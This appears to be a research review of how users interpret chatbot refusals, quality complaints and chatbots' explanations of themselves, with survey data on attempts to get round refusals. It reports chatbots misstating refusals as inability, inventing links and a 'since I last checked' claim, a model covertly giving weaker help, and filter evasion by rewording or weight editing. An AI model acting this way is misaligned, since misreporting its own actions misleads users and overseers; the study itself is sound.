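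Several rows apply to refusals. A user who credits a phrase with getting past a refusal because one retry succeeded has mistaken a single sample for the model's usual behavior. A user who thinks the chatbot holds earlier requests against them needs to know what the product stores. They could test the belief by comparing repeated requests from their own account with the same requests from a new one.

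The belief in a removable filter matters most here because it leads people to expect that the right trick will uncover an unrestricted chatbot. The belief is partly true, since people who run DeepSeek's published weights themselves avoid the filters in its official app. Trained refusals can also be reduced. Lin describes groups that trained DeepSeek-R1 further on factual answers to questions it had previously avoided. Others edited or compressed the weights to remove the parts most associated with censorship. Both approaches reportedly produced models that refused fewer political questions and kept most of their other abilities.

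Removing a model's filters and refusals does not make it neutral, because before its safety training it had already absorbed the norms, omissions and biases of the text it learned from. The altered versions of R1 are not R1 in an original state either, because their makers had to decide which answers counted as factual and uncensored.

Lin's own example supports the folk theory more than the word "misconception" suggests. If researchers can remove the parts of a model most associated with censorship and leave its other abilities largely intact, then refusing is at least partly separable from the rest of the model. Lin accepts this, calling the censorship a "substantial but partly editable component" of what the model has learned. A fair correction would therefore be that some refusals come from filters and some from training, and that a company can change both, but that neither change reveals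 what the chatbot "really thinks". If a user rewords a refused request and gets an answer, that answer is still a product of the same training.

Lin's test for this belief is to compare a model before and after safety training while keeping any outside filters the same. Outsiders can do this only if the company publishes the weights of both versions. Otherwise, the company would have to run the comparison itself.

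It is also unclear how many people hold this belief. Lin calls it common but gives no figures. When Lin applied the table to the AI policies of scientific publishers and psychology associations, this was the only one of the six misconceptions that did not appear. That may be because the policies are about writing and reviewing papers and contain little about how companies train models.

### Politeness, orders and promised tips

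Users also exchange advice on how to talk to chatbots. Some recommend being polite, while others suggest giving orders, offering money or telling the chatbot it is an expert. Researchers have tested this advice by repeating questions many times, but they have mostly measured whether the answers were correct, not whether the chatbot refused.

*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on difficult science questions, asking each question 100 times per wording. The wordings included "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". On individual questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed between these two wordings by up to 60 percentage points, with "please" doing better on some questions and "I order you" on others. Across all the questions, the differences balanced out.

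A gap of 60 points over 100 repeats is far too large to be chance, so a user who finds that politeness helps with a particular question may be right about that question. But it would be a mistake to treat this as a general rule, because the same word can make things worse on the next question, and its effect is hard to predict.

Studies with fewer questions can easily miss this balancing out. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found that GPT-4o answered 84.8 percent of very rude prompts correctly, compared with 80.8 percent of very polite ones. But the study used only 50 questions, so the gap amounts to two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on more than 1,400 questions, with ten runs for each tone. Its very polite prompts began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and its very rude ones "You poor creature,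 do you even know how to solve this?" Rudeness significantly reduced accuracy only on some humanities tasks, and only for the GPT and Llama models, not for Gemini. Most of the effect disappeared when the tasks within each field were combined.

Tone can still change the length of a reply, which users may notice. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o's average accuracy over ten runs of 570 questions was 88.7 percent for polite prompts and 89.0 percent for rude ones, but its replies to the rude prompts were about 12 percent shorter. A user who notices the shorter replies might wrongly conclude that rudeness makes the answers better or worse.

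Tone may also matter more when researchers use broader measures of quality. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Kumar (2026) scored 22,500 prompts and replies in three languages on qualities such as clarity and depth, and found that politeness improved the average score by up to 11 percent. The effect varied by language and model, so this doesn't support a general rule either.

Promising models money does not appear to make them more accurate. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks from economics experiments, with 20 runs of each task. Promising payment for every correct answer had no detectable effect. The models were already perfect at simple addition, but they solved only 25 percent of the small Sudoku puzzles under a neutral prompt, so they had plenty of room to improve there.

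Other promised rewards can change a model's style. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes a test that gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B math problems and promised praise for either caution or confident, concise answers. The model hedged in three or four of 24 runs when the prompt favored caution, and in one of 24 when it favored confidence. With more reasoning, it solved 19 problems under the cautious prompt and 16 under the confident one, but with less reasoning it solved the same number under both. The test was too small to show whether the wording affects accuracy.

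Telling six models to act as experts also did not consistently improve their answers to graduate-level questions and sometimes made them worse, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Polite or official-sounding wording could still affect refusals. A model may answer a science question equally well however it is worded, yet respond differently to a borderline request when the wording suggests a different purpose. A company that wants to correct this kind of advice should run the repeat test on its own refusals before telling users that wording makes no difference.

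### Complaints that a chatbot has got worse

Users who start getting worse answers sometimes conclude that the company has secretly weakened the model, perhaps to save money. This is hard for them to test because they usually can't go back to the old version. In two cases, Anthropic investigated complaints about its chatbot, Claude, and published its findings, so users' explanations can be compared with what the company found.

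In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's replies had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, confirmed that a bug had affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and that its impact grew from August 29. Another bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 between August 26 and September 5.

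Anthropic then published a technical postmortem describing three faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system had sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some replies, and chosen lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 were affected in the worst hour.

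The users were right that quality had fallen, and they noticed before Anthropic had identified the problem. They were also right that quality was inconsistent. The faults affected only some requests at any time, so two users could honestly disagree about whether Claude had changed. On the cause, Anthropic said it never intentionally lowers quality "as a result of demand or other factors". Its detailed account makes this claim more believable, but outsiders could not inspect the systems to check it.

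The complaints returned in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits sometimes made the tool appear frozen. Users said that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
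- On March 26, it introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it at every turn instead, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes that the same bug made users reach their usage limits sooner. It fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Later tests showed a 3 percent drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

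Users had correctly noticed the forgetfulness, the odd choices and that they were reaching their limits faster. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the problems because the changes affected different users at different times, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the reasoning bug. The company took more than a week to find and confirm that bug's cause.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that many users instead suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but attributed the problems to the three changes.

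Users were right that Claude Code got worse. Part of the decline was deliberate in the sense that Anthropic chose the lower reasoning effort after its own tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence". It explained that choice in a message inside the product, but the bug was neither deliberate nor announced. It remains unproven whether a shortage of computing power influenced any of the decisions. A company might want faster replies and lower usage with or without a shortage.

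Outside measurements did not settle whether Claude's code had become worse. Nolan reports that the cybersecurity firm TrustedSec measured a 47 percent drop in its quality. The security company Veracode found that the new Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1, which is little evidence of a decline.

Anthropic's early responses also made its later explanation harder to accept. According to Nolan, the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some users said they felt "gaslit". One user wrote that they appreciated the postmortem but did not trust that all the problems were fixed. Users' suspicion of secret weakening is also sometimes correct. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that this model at first gave deliberately weaker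 help with some AI research without notifying the user.

Outsiders can detect some silent changes with a more sensitive version of the repeat test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, the researchers repeated the request, averaged the logarithm of each token's probability, and compared the averages from two dates. They then shuffled the replies between the dates many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large.

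The method could detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost an estimated 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues used it to monitor 189 programming interfaces for over four months and found likely changes at several providers. However, only 23 percent of the interfaces they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter supplied the necessary probabilities, and the test shows that something changed but not what, why or whether the answers got worse. It can also miss changes in the product around the model. In the spring 2026 episode, all three changes were in Anthropic's products and its programming interface was unaffected, so monitoring that interface would have missed the problems that Claude Code's users rightly complained about.

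## Judging what a chatbot says about its own refusal

Many users ask a chatbot why it declined a request, but few will send the request 40 times to find out. A self-explanation is what a chatbot says when someone asks why it behaved as it did. Self-explanations are easy to get and usually sound sensible, so users, and sometimes journalists, treat them as inside information.

### What a self-explanation can draw on

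Suppose a chatbot has refused to write the poisoning scene for the murder-mystery party, and the user types "Why did you refuse?" The product sends the language model one long text containing the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new question. The model then generates a plausible continuation. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, explains what shapes the result. It comes down to three sources:

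- Training gives the model general knowledge about chatbots and habits of replying. The model may have learned that companies forbid help with poisoning, but much of what it learned may concern other or older systems.
- The system prompt may contain the actual rule. The airline's assistant that discusses only flights, for example, could correctly give its instructions as the reason.
- The visible conversation contains the request and the refusal. The model can point to the word "poisoned", but the word's presence does not show that it caused the refusal.

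Other causes may leave no trace in that text. If a classifier stopped the request, the model may never have received it. After a fallback, one model may have written the refusal while another explains it. A company can give the model such facts, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. But a model without this information can still produce a fluent answer. The text also doesn't show whether the refusal happened by chance and another attempt at the same request would have produced the scene.

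Erdal argues that a chatbot has no memory of why it produced an earlier reply and so cannot meaningfully explain it. This claim is a little too strong, because the same model repeats much of the computation that led to the refusal when it rereads the conversation. Its explanation could therefore in principle reflect the real cause, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

Sampling affects explanations too. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that a model may describe its own capabilities differently each time someone asks the same question. A user who asks only once therefore sees just one of several possible explanations.

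### Reasons given in the refusal itself

Refusals often include a reason, so the user doesn't need to ask for one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* classified the reasons in models' replies to requests they mostly declined. About 70 percent of the refusals appealed to ethics, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited a policy and 1 percent cited a lack of ability. Models differed greatly, with Claude Opus 4.6 appealing to ethics in 92 percent of its refusals and GPT-4o giving no reason in 92 percent of its refusals. A stated reason may reflect a model's usual way of declining more than the particular request.

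"I can't" is an especially unreliable phrase in a chatbot's refusal. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes behavior rules for OpenAI's models that call for a short apology and "a brief statement of inability to comply with the request". A model that follows these rules will write "I can't help with that" about things it is able to do.

The opposite mistake also happens. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) draws on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. In one conversation, the chatbot declined to collect data from a website, saying this was "unethical and against the policies of OpenAI". It had no internet access, so it could not have done the task anyway. A user who believed the stated reason might have looked for a more permissive chatbot when they needed one with web access.

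Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes a chatbot that may have presented a prohibition as an inability. In one 86-turn conversation, it analyzed various companies and institutions but repeatedly declined to evaluate its own provider, saying that the function was "not available" or that it would need internal documents. The second reason is doubtful, because the chatbot presumably had no internal documents from the other companies either. The case is a reason to test for this pattern, but one conversation with one user can't show that it is common, and Lee makes no claim about the cause or about other models.

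Research on models' internals offers one possible reason for such mix-ups. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examined models with published weights and compared refusals caused by missing knowledge with those caused by safety training. It found that both kinds begin with a shared internal commitment to decline, which the model then narrows to one type. If so, a model could be firmly committed to refusing and still misstate the reason. The study did not test whether this happens, and it covered only single requests, not follow-up questions.

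### How users demand an explanation

Erdal studied how people hold chatbots to account by searching WildChat for conversations in which a user kept objecting to an error. Erdal found 24 and analyzed six closely in the thesis. These conversations concern factual errors and broken links, not refusals, but they show what happens when users demand an explanation.

Erdal identifies four practices. Users contradicted the chatbot, tested it with questions whose answers they already knew, suggested a cause for an error and asked the chatbot to confirm it, or complained to it. Suggesting a cause is the most relevant practice for refusals, because it gives the chatbot a folk theory to agree with.

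In one conversation, the chatbot gave the wrong catalog number for an asteroid. The user corrected it, then asked, "why did you say 11195? did you hallucinate?" The chatbot denied this and blamed "an error in the information provided". When the user insisted, it said that it could not hallucinate because it did not have human states. Later it suggested that it had perhaps mixed up two pieces of information. The user had no way to choose between these explanations, and eventually gave up and asked about the asteroid again with the correct number.

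Another user had told the chatbot to play a character that could do anything and that made up answers when it didn't know them. After several invented download links failed, the user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" The chatbot replied, "You got me there!" and apologized for misleading them. The user answered, "Dick move dude". The user could tell that the links were fake by trying them, but only the confession indicated that the chatbot intended to deceive. The user's own instructions were a more likely cause of the fake links.

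When a user treats an error as something the chatbot must answer for, the chatbot produces the apology or excuse that would normally follow. Erdal calls this "performative accountability". After giving three broken links, one chatbot said the page might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. But when a user simply asked the chatbot to rewrite a paragraph without an incorrect detail, it did so with no apology or explanation.

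Erdal's method exaggerates how often this happens, because 19 of the 24 conversations came from a search for chatbots that apologized twice in a row. The models are also old. Still, the conversations show that users can take these explanations seriously, even when they know chatbots make things up. Someone who asks "Did you refuse because of my politics?" also risks getting an answer shaped by the question.

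### Grok's accounts of its own suspension

On August 11, 2025, Elon Musk's social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI. Users asked Grok why it had been suspended. According to Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), nobody gave an official explanation, although Gizmodo (2025) reports that X vaguely mentioned "inappropriate posts".

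Grok told some users that X had suspended it for saying that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. At other times it blamed technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, or users who had flagged incorrect answers. It told a reporter that an update in July had loosened its filters, and added, "Musk and xAI are censoring me." Here the chatbot itself supplied the folk theory of a "true self" held back by rules.

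Some of the answers sounded like the results of an investigation. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) quotes a soon-deleted reply that blamed coordinated complaints from pro-Israel groups "per X logs". None of the reports indicates that Grok could read such logs. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quotes a more cautious reply, which said that the reason "remains unclear" because X and xAI had made no official statement, then described what "Grok itself" had claimed in deleted posts. This reply reads like a summary of public information, which may be all that Grok had.

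The New Arab's headline nevertheless presented the posts about Gaza as the cause, although the article's evidence was Grok's own replies. The article did mention that Grok gave mixed answers about Gaza and might be unreliable. Dawn handled the same material better by making the conflicting explanations its main subject.

Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He was in a position to find out, but he also had an interest in playing the matter down, and he gave no details. The posts about Gaza may have led to the suspension, but Grok's replies don't establish this, even when repeated.

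A similar mistake followed in January 2026, when several news outlets reported that Grok had apologized for generating a sexualized image of two young girls. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that a user had asked Grok to write "a heartfelt apology note". Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology" and got one that dismissed the image as "just pixels". The apology also said that xAI was reviewing the failure to prevent similar ones, and outsiders could at least check whether anything at the company had changed. Days later, Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in Grok's public output in under five minutes.

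Techdirt concludes that a language model can never admit to anything. This is sound advice to journalists about corporate responsibility, because a chatbot's apology does not commit the company. But some of what a model generates about itself may still be informative.

### How much models know about themselves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions about their own behavior with what they then did. They used 12 model versions from six labs and nine sets of tests, covering behavior such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. For each situation, a model estimated how often it would behave that way. The researchers scored the estimates by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relationship.

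The average correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions. But it was 0.28 when the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when they used the average of other models' predictions about themselves. The models' predictions apparently contained some information about how AI assistants behave, but very little that was specific to the model making them.

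Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. For a described harmful behavior, they estimated their own rate as 15 percentage points lower, on average. The newest models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the study could not rule out a small improvement. The main weakness of this evidence for refusals is that the models predicted rates across many situations, whereas a user wants an explanation of one reply.

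Explanations of individual replies do better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its behavior helps someone else predict what it will do, and helps more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. This held for every family of models tested, including Google's Gemma 3, which does not write out its reasoning before answering. The paper cautions that an explanation can improve predictions without containing the true reason.

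The two studies are compatible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may have access to a property of a single reply, because the computation that produces the reply represents that property, but not to a rate that exists only across thousands of conversations. If so, a chatbot could explain a single refusal somewhat better than it could say how often it refuses questions about abortion.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained to predict that same behavior. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally good at predicting similar models, and that a model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that, in the tasks it studied,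 a simple statistical test using only the input did as well as the models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that models can sometimes state rules they learned in training but were never told, and that training can improve this ability.

For someone judging a refusal, the accuracy of the chatbot's explanation matters more than whether it comes from introspection, but there is little direct evidence on how accurate these explanations are. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained a model to explain how a change in its system prompt, such as describing a children's homework program or a sex-education teacher, would affect its refusals. The model never learned to say that a prompt would make it refuse a request it would otherwise answer, because the training data contained almost no such cases.

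*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a simple test that a company could run on its own chatbot. The tester asks the model whether it would refuse a request, sends the request in a new conversation, and compares the prediction with the result. Since refusals vary between runs, the tester needs to repeat each request several times. Accurate predictions would show that the model can anticipate its refusals, but not that it can identify their cause.

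### Reading the reasoning text

Some chatbots show users a reasoning text, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. If it includes "this might break the policy on weapons", a user will probably take that as the reason for the refusal. But a reasoning text can leave out what influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, describes tests in which researchers planted hints in a prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. In experiments from the 1970s, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

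Readers may not recognize the important sentence even when it is there. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for 15 school-level math problems. The researchers removed one sentence at a time, left the others in place, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the removed one. They set the temperature to 0 to keep random variation from causing the change.

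They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, participants had to pick which of four marked sentences the model had needed to produce a later one. They averaged 29 percent correct, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent. Neither experience with AI nor time spent on a question made a detectable difference. The most popular answer was correct on only 40 percent of the questions, so agreement among readers was not a good guide.

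One problem concerned a man who runs 60-meter sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made an important difference to that sentence. Removing an earlier sentence that restated the distance did not, although it seems the more likely influence.

This example also shows a limit of the test. The distance was in the original problem, so the model could have restated it without the earlier, apparently empty remark. That remark affected what the model did next, but this doesn't show that it was the reason for the final answer. The results also varied by model. Participants scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 20.9 percent, below chance, on Qwen-3's. Levy and colleagues provide good evidence that people misjudge how these texts work, but they didn't test whether people would misidentify the reason for a refusal.

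### Which claims to check, and against what

A self-explanation is most useful as a suggestion about what to test. It should count as a finding only when evidence from outside the chatbot's replies supports it. Asking the chatbot again, or asking it whether it is sure, does not provide such evidence. Erdal reproduces an experiment in which a chatbot said that 9791 was not a prime number, changed its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", and changed it back when the user asked again. (It is prime.)

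| What the chatbot says | What to check it against | Without that check |
|---|---|---|
| "Your request mentioned poison" | The conversation | Anyone with the transcript can settle this |
| "Company policy forbids this" | The published policy, which may still not be the cause | Report only that the chatbot cited a policy |
| "I can't open links" | The product's documentation and a harmless link | Do not report it as a missing capability |
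| "That word caused the refusal" | Repeated requests with and without the word | Treat it as a hypothesis |
| "I would never refuse that" | Repeated requests in new conversations | Do not rely on it |
| "A different model answered you" | The model label in the product, or company records | Do not report it as a switch |
| "A filter blocked you" or "your account has a flag" | An error code or the company's logs | Do not report it as a finding |
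| "The company is censoring me" or "we are fixing this" | Company documents, accountable people and later behavior | Do not report it as a finding |

Some claims need more than one check. If a chatbot says it refused to write a murder-mystery scene because company policy forbids stories about poison, users can look for the rule in the published policy and repeatedly request scenes with and without poison to see whether poison makes a difference. Neither check shows whether a classifier or the model applied the rule, so that part of the explanation remains unverified unless the company confirms it.

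A reporter or researcher can still quote an unverified self-explanation if the chatbot's behavior is the subject. The quotation should come with the exact question, the date and the product, because the wording of the question may have suggested the answer. For example, a reporter can accurately write "When a user asked why X had suspended it, Grok blamed its posts about Gaza," but would need another source to write "X suspended Grok over its posts about Gaza."

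## Predicting attempts to get round a refusal

Users can act on their own explanation of a refusal whether or not it is true, and they commonly try again to get what the chatbot declined to provide. To predict these attempts, a company needs to know how many people make them, what they hope to get, and whether their explanation of the refusal makes any difference. The evidence suggests that explanations affect how people try, but it is much less clear that they affect how many people do.

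### How many people try

The best figures come from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). In June and July 2024, the researchers screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 1,166 who used a chatbot at least once a week, 1,043 completed the main survey. The researchers dropped 137 who failed a check question, answered too fast or turned out not to use chatbots, and analyzed the other 906.

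Of these regular users, 351 said a chatbot had intentionally refused them an answer or a task (186 once, 165 several times). And 231 said they had tried to make the chatbot produce something it had at first intentionally refused (114 once, 117 several times).

Of the 351 people who had met a refusal, 231 (66 percent) had tried to get round one. Those 231 were about 25 percent of all 906 regular users. The first rate is the better measure of how people react to refusals. The second measures how widespread the behavior is among a chatbot's regular users, so it also depends on how many of them meet a refusal, which was 39 percent in this survey.

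Suppose a company corrects many of its false refusals and halves the share of users who meet one. If people react as before, the first rate stays at 66 percent while the second falls to about 13 percent. Someone who watched only the second rate might conclude that users had become more accepting of refusals, when fewer users were meeting them.

Both rates are shares of people, not of refusals. A person who met 50 refusals and tried to get round one of them counts the same as a person who contested all 50, so a company can't forecast attempts by taking two thirds of its daily refusals. Only 36 percent of the adults screened were regular users, and a quarter of that group is about 9 percent of adults, so it would be wrong to report that a quarter of British adults jailbreak chatbots. Less frequent users might raise that 9 percent figure, but the main survey left them out.

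Grosse and Ebert themselves give the second rate as 28 percent, because they divide by the 834 people with a recorded answer to the question about refusals. They do not explain why the other 72 have no recorded answer. In their discussion they call the rate "nearly a third", which is too high whether the total is 834 or 906.

The wording of the questions matters more than these differences. Someone who had explained a misread request more clearly could answer yes, and so could someone who had used an elaborate trick. Both count as jailbreaking in the broad sense, but a company is unlikely to want to treat them alike. The survey also did not ask whether the attempts worked. The questions were about intentional refusals, with the example of a chatbot saying it is not allowed to answer. People who thought the chatbot was unable to help may therefore have answered that it had never refused them,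 so the 351 are mostly people who already saw the refusal as deliberate.

Of the 520 men, 168 (32 percent) had tried to get round a refusal, compared with 60 of the 380 women (16 percent). Men may have met more refusals because of what they asked for, rather than being more persistent, but the paper does not report how many men and women had met one. People who rated themselves as good with chatbots also tried more often, as did very new and very long-standing users. But none of these traits reliably predicted attempts in a regression, a statistical model that considers them together, so a company has little basis for guessing from a user's profile who will try.

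These answers describe the chatbots of mid-2024 and earlier, mainly ChatGPT, which 93 percent of the participants used. Companies have since changed their models and what those models refuse, so the figures are best used as a baseline for a new survey. That survey should also ask what people thought had caused the refusal, which Grosse and Ebert did not ask. However, 199 people said they had noticed the refusal because the chatbot showed its policy or terms of use, so they had seen at least an official reason.

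### What people want from an attempt

The survey offered three motives, and people could choose more than one. Of the 231 people who had tried, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities or limits, 121 did it for entertainment, and 120 wanted specific information. The researchers added the most common answer, exploring capabilities or limits, after volunteers who tested a draft of the questionnaire suggested it.

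Many people had mixed motives, with 65 choosing two and 38 choosing all three. The paper reports that another 191 had only one, but that would make 294 people, and the total was 231. Subtracting the 103 with mixed motives from 231 leaves 128. The other totals support this figure. People chose the three motives 370 times in all, and those with mixed motives made 244 of these choices, which leaves 126 people with one motive each. Two more people gave reasons of their own, which makes 128.

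Nearly half of those who tried (111 people) did not choose information. For many of them, getting past the refusal may have mattered more than the answer. A better explanation of the rule might not discourage someone who enjoys the challenge, but it might help someone who needs the information and could get it another way.

Earlier interviews describe the enthusiasts in more detail. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They started with the people most active in sharing jailbreaks online and asked each to suggest others. The participants' employers included a cannabis farm, Microsoft and Google.

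Most of these people acted mainly out of curiosity, for fun or out of concern about harm. One described getting "trapped for an hour or two" by an idle question about what a model would do. Another wanted to show the public that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not have the technology under control. Some also stood to gain something, such as a job or an audience. One participant's post had reached about 100,000 people.

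The participants said they meant no harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people who did would be unlikely to admit it, and that the study deliberately looked at people who shared their results openly. It therefore can't show how common malicious motives are. The paper also cites an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 people, in which even users with no special training managed to jailbreak chatbots.

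Interviewees also used metaphors for the model, most often a fortress with walls, guards and back doors, and next most often an object to push around. Others spoke of steering a vehicle, bending a material, invoking a deity or commanding a captive, and two described the model's ethics as "baked into" it.

The fortress metaphor fits the belief that a removable filter surrounds an unrestricted model, while the cake metaphor is closer to what safety training does. But these metaphors are weak evidence of what anyone believed about a particular refusal. Inie and colleagues identified them by grouping remarks about testing models in general, and participants did not hold to them firmly. One participant described an ethics layer on top of the model, then immediately corrected this to "baked into it".

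People also try to override chatbots that have not refused them anything. On social media, some users who suspect that an account is automated try to expose it by publicly getting it to drop its instructions. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, defend this as a peaceful way of resisting disinformation. Their example is a widely shared screenshot in which an account posting Russian propaganda about Ukraine answers an unrelated, harmless request. They label the screenshot unverified and give no data on how many users do this or how often it works. The test can also mislead, because a bot that resists it may pass for a person.

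### Matching explanations to responses

Each explanation a user might have for a refusal implies a different obstacle, and so a different way past it. In theory, this makes it easier to predict how someone will try to get round a refusal than whether they will try. The evidence that people respond as expected is much stronger for some explanations than for others.

A user who thinks the chatbot misunderstood has a reason to clarify. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examines how people experience refusals when they turn to chatbots for mental health support. One participant had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot treated this as a request for medical advice. Participants wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before declining, which shows that they wanted to clarify but not that they went on to do so. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, one of the two people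 who gave their own reason for trying again wrote that the chatbot had "interpreted my input incorrectly". The survey did not record what that person typed next, so we can't tell whether they clarified their request.

The link between believing that a filter reacts to forbidden words and rewording the request has the most support. One example is the Reddit user in Gao and colleagues' study who redid a message ten times. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, found the same pattern in 254 comments on 41 videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Commenters assumed that a filter reacted to particular words, shared other ways to phrase the same idea, and treated the restrictions as puzzles. Some commenters also criticized videos that used real people's images without consent, so a community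 that shares ways round a filter can still have limits of its own.

The Sora study is limited as evidence about chatbots because making a video differs from holding a conversation. Public comments also do not show whether a person first suspected a forbidden word or copied a tip that came with that explanation.

Users may not see rewording a prompt as getting round a rule. Gao and colleagues found that the policies of all 14 AI products they examined in late 2024 prohibited users from overcoming the system's restrictions. Yet the help page of one of them, the image generator DreamStudio, advised users to try a different prompt if they were unhappy that an image was blurred. A user who followed that advice would reasonably see it as normal use.

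Users who believe that rules hold back a chatbot's "true self" might naturally try to free it, but this link is largely a guess. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that every participant treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed a bond with it. The chatbots seemed to encourage this, as they were 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. But someone can believe that a chatbot is sentient without believing that rules are silencing it, let alone trying to free it.

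*Lost in Delusion* (2026) tests how safely language models respond to delusions. The researchers instructed some simulated users to want to "free" or "protect" the chatbot, so that wish is an assumption of the test. The actions in those instructions, such as contacting companies and writing manifestos, are also closer to campaigning than to jailbreaking.

Other explanations can discourage users from trying again or lead them to try another chatbot. One user in the Reddit study had received so many warnings that they became afraid of triggering more and stopped trying. The Copilot user who wondered whether Copilot was unable to open a file gave the task to three other chatbots.

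| What the user thinks happened | Response this makes sensible | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misunderstood | Clarify the request | Partly observed: people want to clarify, and one survey respondent tried again |
| A forbidden word triggered a filter | Reword the request | Observed in users' own accounts and shared tips |
| Warnings are adding up against the user | Ask less, or more cautiously | Observed in one user's account |
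| The chatbot lacks the ability | Simplify the task or use another tool | Using another tool observed in one user's account, the rest inferred |
| The filter is random | Send the same request again | Inferred |
| The company is censoring the subject | Complain or use another chatbot | Inferred |
| Rules hold back the chatbot's "true self" | Try to free it | Inferred: only related beliefs are documented |

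Even the observed links are based on self-reports. None of these studies compares users who suspected that a forbidden word had triggered the refusal with similar users who did not. Both groups might reword their requests equally often, since rewording is an obvious thing to try.

### Whether the motive comes first

A more serious objection is that the user's explanation of a refusal may not cause the attempt to get round it. Someone who badly wants an answer has a reason to believe the refusal was a mistake, because this makes trying again seem legitimate. The survey respondent who said the chatbot had misread the request also wrote that they were "doing nothing wrong". Their explanation may accurately describe what led to the attempt, or it may justify something they would have done anyway.

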